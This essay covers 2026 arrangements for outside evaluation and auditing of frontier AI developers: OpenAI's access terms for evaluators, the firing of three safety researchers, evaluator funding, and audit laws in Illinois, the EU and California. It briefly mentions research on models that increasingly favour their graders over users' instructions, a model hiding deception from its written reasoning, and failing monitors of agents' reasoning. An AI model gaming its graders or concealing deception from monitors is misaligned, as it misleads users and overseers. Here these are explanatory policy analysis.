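Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who haven't been approved.

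The restriction does little harm when Apollo knows what it needs. If it wants to understand how a monitor works, it can ask for the engineer who built it, and OpenAI has good reason to send someone well informed. The restriction does more harm when an evaluator doesn't know a problem exists. An unapproved employee might be the only person willing to mention it, and she would have to tell her employer that she wanted to talk.

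Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx thought only two of the four organisations had permission to speak to staff, and objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack would be unusually useful because it contains what employees told one another before they knew an evaluator might read it, but it also contains secrets about unrelated projects. Giving evaluators access to selected channels would address some of OpenAI's concern, provided they had some say in the selection.

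Earlier arrangements were less restrictive in some respects. Anthropic let METR contact employees privately in 2025, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming. OpenAI's new list doesn't prevent that kind of help, but employees' willingness to offer it depends partly on what they think happened to three colleagues in October.

### Three dismissals and two explanations

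At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and alignment. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes.

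Korbak and Balesni linked the dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

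Korbak had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believed this, not his communication with METR, was the real reason the company had dismissed him. Wang warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with external researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its own staff. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

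Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said OpenAI suspected the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. It has not publicly established what information the three mishandled, who received it, or what the additional breach was, and it is unclear whether it told them about that breach. There is also no public proof that their safety concerns played any part in the decision to fire them.

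The two accounts overlap. OpenAI may have seen mishandling where Korbak saw a necessary part of his work. An engineer who explains why an agent behaved strangely may have to mention how the company trained it, and he can't always know in advance how much a manager would want him to say. Clearer rules might have prevented the dispute if this is roughly what happened, but they would have made little difference if one of the three deliberately leaked secrets or if OpenAI invented a pretext.

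Employees can't see the evidence either, so they have to choose how cautious to be without knowing which explanation is right. An employee who sees only a small chance of losing her job for a candid answer may still decide it isn't worth the risk. Putting her on an approved list helps a little, because it shows that OpenAI wants her to talk. It would help more if the company also wrote down which subjects she may discuss.

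Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. The November announcement is evidence against that fear, since OpenAI chose METR as one of its four evaluators and gave it some freedom to set its own priorities. But the project is narrower than METR wanted, and it is unclear whether the dismissals contributed to the narrower scope.

### Whether this is employee-level access

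In September, Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access. Von Arx told NPR that the terms were much narrower, comparing evaluators to an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a rather weak source, paraphrases a post in which Korbak said the terms contradicted Altman's pledge and treated auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

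The evaluators' own statements support the critics on this point. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo calls its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, although it said in September that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House accord, under which the company had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Thezvi pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's more demanding promise.

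OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of starting with limited projects. A company may discover during a six-week pilot that its logs are hard to use or that its security rules stop evaluators from running their software, and it would rather learn this before admitting more people.

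It is a weaker defence against the charge that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise. "Employee-level" is vague, but an ordinary reader would expect it to include talking to colleagues without asking permission each time. Altman chose the phrase despite the lack of an industry standard. The November agreements probably don't provide what he promised, though OpenAI may still provide it later. Its follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early test, because both sides have said they intend it to involve broader and deeper access.

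Mother Jones went further and argued that an investigation of OpenAI couldn't be truly independent while the company dictated different terms to each evaluator and had the final say on much of what they studied. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms aren't necessarily a defect, since Apollo needs training records that Transluce may not. But they make it easier for a developer to find the least demanding evaluator for each subject, and harder for readers to tell whether an evaluator left something out by its own judgement or because of its contract.

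Apollo and Transluce had practical reasons to sign anyway. Transluce will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and it hopes the pilot will lead to a larger programme. Apollo called its agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. Its earlier work with OpenAI included research showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over a user's instructions. Examining real training runs is an obvious next stage, and Apollo could not do it from outside.

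The evaluators also secured the right to tell readers what was wrong with the arrangement. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will describe its operating conditions using the AEF-1 standard, and takes no payment from OpenAI. A developer can still benefit from respected evaluators' reputations while giving them less than it promised, but that is harder when the evaluators say so on the day they sign. The arrangement would look worse if OpenAI kept extending the pilots without widening access, because OpenAI would gain some of the evaluators' credibility with each new announcement.

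METR has close to employee-level access at Anthropic and can dispute redactions in public. OpenAI has announced nothing as broad for any of its four evaluators. But newcomers in Anthropic's first tier need the company's approval before they publish, while Transluce has editorial control during its first pilot at OpenAI and can take its objections, along with the unredacted findings, to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

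## 2026 to 2028: who pays and selects evaluators, and what the law will require

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR takes none from any AI company, so both need other funding. An evaluator that fears losing its income may hold back, much as one that fears losing its access may. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year, but the developers will still choose and pay the auditors.

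### The evaluations behind 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026, linked every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that did the work and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' system cards, and some had received money from the developers they helped to evaluate.

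Some clustering would occur even if funders picked evaluators at random, so the researchers also compared the actual funding with what chance would produce. The funding came from a small set of recurring foundations, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance could explain. This doesn't show that any funder influenced a finding. But two evaluators who seem to confirm each other's results may depend on the same donor, and a foundation that changes its priorities could weaken several evaluators at once.

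The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Some developers don't name their evaluators, and METR published its study of four companies under its own name, so that work would count only if a system card cited it. Developers also run many internal tests they never mention. The true share of internal work could therefore be higher or lower than 68%. The count also gives an afternoon's automated test the same weight as three weeks of expert work.

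### What each source of money encourages

METR can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also receives some government money, through support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI.

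METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't have to please a paying customer. However, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support large-scale evaluation. Donors' views can also put pressure on evaluators. A foundation that donates because it fears an AI catastrophe may be more interested in alarming results than in dull ones, while an evaluator that wants a developer to invite it back has reason to be reassuring. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could satisfy both by being alarming about AI in general and lenient toward the developer that gave it access.

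In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat frightening test results to their own advantage, through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. He worries that this makes evaluators look like collaborators in the companies' publicity.

Developers' fees could fund much more work than charity does, but they give evaluators a reason to keep developers happy. Banning payments that depend on the result only partly solves this, because a disappointed developer can still pay in full and hire another evaluator the next year. Government funding avoids this problem, but a government hoping to attract AI companies may not want bad news about them, and a new government may cut the budget.

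METR receives significant amounts of free model use from developers, a form of support that is easy to overlook. It uses this for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew it would make METR's other work more expensive too. METR could reduce this dependence by paying the normal price for any use unrelated to evaluating that developer.

A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. No single company could then stop paying an evaluator it disliked, but the industry as a whole could underfund the scheme unless the law fixed the contributions. Someone would also have to choose the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

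### Auditing compliance and evaluating a model

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law and its own published rules require. A model evaluation investigates what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons and to have a committee read the results before release. An auditor might find the test results and the committee's minutes and report full compliance, while an evaluator might find that the test measured only textbook microbiology. The evaluator could also find the model harmless while the auditor discovers that the committee never met.

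Illinois will require an audit and the EU's code calls for an evaluation, so a developer that satisfies one may have done little towards the other.

### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

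From 2028, these developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess risks, and the developer's report on each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't require anyone to let an outsider test a model, so a developer could perhaps comply by explaining that it had used no third-party evaluators.

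The developer selects the auditor and doesn't need the state's approval. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published under the Act. This is stronger than Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which lets OpenAI withhold material to protect intellectual property. An Illinois developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, but it must still show the documents. It is less clear whether "materials" includes a model the auditor can query or an engineer it can question. An auditor could reasonably argue that it can't assess internal controls without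 talking to the people who operate them.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to dispute the redactions in public, and the developer may impose confidentiality rules that would prevent it. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may struggle to tell whether a redaction was justified.

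A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these penalties. The smallest company the law covers has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum first penalty. For a company that wants customers to trust it, the bad publicity could well cost more than the penalty.

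Developers had some influence on these terms. The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that legislators clarified what qualifications the auditor needs, what the audit contains and how proprietary information is protected, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. Legislators also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

### The EU code and its exceptions

A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

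Appendix 3.5 covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its central requirement, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is that developers "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The developer appoints the evaluators but, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, needn't appoint any if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

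The exception for similar models depends partly on benchmark scores. But two models with the same scores can behave differently if, for example, one has learned to hide deception from its written reasoning. An external evaluation is one way to find such a difference, so the exception could remove that check when it is most needed.

The other exception could affect bargaining over access agreements. If the few qualified evaluators all refused a developer's terms because it insisted on approving their reports, the developer could claim it was unable to appoint anyone. A regulator would need to ask what terms the developer had offered as well as whom it had approached. While the EU was drafting the Code, interface, a European think tank, recommended allowing an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. It thought a general requirement would also give new evaluators the confidence to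 enter the market.

Under the Code, developers should report to the EU's AI Office on each model, but the public may receive only a summary. A developer that breaches the AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Turning away an evaluator isn't automatically a breach, because the developer could argue that it had met the Act's requirements another way.

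### California: recognising and registering auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about external evaluators. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

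SB 813 gives developers a small reason to take part, because if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. Under an earlier version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

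AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of internal controls that state law requires, so a test of what a model can do would probably not count as a covered audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have made them wait 12 months after the audit, as senior bank examiners must.

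The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The worry is fair because registration may look like a state endorsement of the auditor's work. The criteria due under SB 813 a year before the register opens could help, but an auditor can register without meeting them.

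| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of review** | Annual audit of compliance | Evaluation of the model | Voluntary assessment by a recognised organisation | Any covered audit of compliance |
| **Who selects the evaluator** | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The company under audit, from the register |
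| **Guaranteed access** | All materials reasonably necessary | Access that meets the Code's standards, usually for at least 20 business days | None | None stated in the official summary |
| **What becomes public** | A summary and the redacted report | Possibly a summary of the developer's report on the model | No findings about developers; the organisations report yearly on their methods and funding | Details of the auditor; the audit report goes to the company |
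| **If the developer refuses** | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | It must qualify for an exception or show compliance another way | Nothing | Nothing; the penalties fall on auditors |

### What Washington has left open

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 lets a company work with either an auditor or an evaluator, although the two do different jobs. It doesn't specify who chooses the outsider, what access the outsider gets, what the outsider may publish or what happens if a company refuses. A company could probably keep its promise by using the audit that Illinois will require anyway, without letting anyone new test a model.

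Congress may eventually set firmer rules. In July 2026, DLA Piper reported that two federal legislators, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". The draft would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government. The risk of losing a licence would give auditors a reason to avoid poor work, although developers would still choose among them. A discussion draft precedes the formal introduction of a bill and imposes no duties.

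A federal law could also displace part of the Illinois law. If Illinois decided that the federal requirements, including those on audits, were at least substantially equivalent to its own, a developer could comply with the federal requirements instead.

### Protecting evaluators and the people who talk to them

The researchers who signed September's open letter wanted protection from retaliation, but the new American laws provide little of it. A safe harbour written into law, unlike one in an access agreement, would also cover evaluators who have no agreement with the developer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) supported safe harbours for third-party evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues would limit them to auditors who follow established best practices. Neither the Illinois Act nor SB 813 contains a safe harbour.

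A safe harbour also wouldn't stop a company from retaliating in the most likely way, by not inviting the evaluator back. The law could hardly force a company to keep the same evaluator indefinitely, but it could require the company to explain a change. American public companies must disclose when they dismiss their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with it. A similar rule for AI would let the public see whether a company had dropped an evaluator soon after a critical report.

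Employees who help evaluators need protection too. The Illinois Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a grave danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These recipients don't include external auditors or evaluators, so an engineer who tells the annual auditor about a broken monitor may have less protection under the Act than one who calls the attorney general. These rules probably wouldn't cover a dispute like the one between OpenAI and its three former researchers over what they had said to outside safety organisations.

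Even covered staff have few remedies under the Illinois Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act creates no right for individuals to sue, whereas California's existing law on frontier AI lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Illinois' general whistleblower law still applies. AB 1405 forbids retaliation by registered auditors but not by developers. Adding auditors and evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell about concerns would be a modest change that could make an audit much more informative.

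### Whether a legal duty makes evaluators freer

The argument for mandates is that a developer legally required to have outside review can't respond to a critical evaluator by going without one. But under the Illinois Act, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so a developer that dislikes a report can look for a more lenient auditor the next year. Mandatory audits failed in Gujarat while factories had the same arrangement. The Act does add a public report signed by the lead auditor, which gives auditors a reputation to protect if readers can tell good work from bad.

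The main objection to compulsory audits is that they become box-ticking exercises. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, list this among the most urgent dangers. The Illinois Act may encourage it by penalising developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves. A cautious lawyer would prefer "We will use external evaluators where appropriate", which is almost impossible to break, over "two external teams will each test the final checkpoint for four weeks", which is easy to break and easy to check. A developer must also publish and justify any change that weakens its framework, which it can avoid by keeping the framework vague from the start.

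Mandatory audits may also make conversations less candid. When METR questioned Anthropic's account of its training in 2025, the company investigated and corrected itself. If an auditor had asked the same question in a compliance audit, Anthropic might have worried that a correction would look like admitting to a false statement, which Illinois can penalize. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reduce this fear, but companies will probably still send lawyers to more of these meetings, and engineers may volunteer less information.

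The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts", which leaves developers free to decide which contexts are appropriate. Its members have an interest in keeping that freedom. There is no direct evidence yet of how candid staff will be with auditors under the Illinois Act, because the audits haven't begun.

The loss of candour would do most harm if compulsory audits replaced voluntary evaluations. The Illinois Act doesn't require this, but a busy company might decide that one group of outsiders is enough. Lenient auditors seem a more serious problem, because they affect the audit itself. Legislators could reduce this problem by having the state assign auditors from a list of qualified candidates.

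Legislators could also prevent regulators from using some disclosures for enforcement. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually not penalise them for what they report. A similar rule for AI could let an engineer tell an evaluator about a failed monitor without creating evidence for a fine, while the company would still have to report serious incidents to the state.
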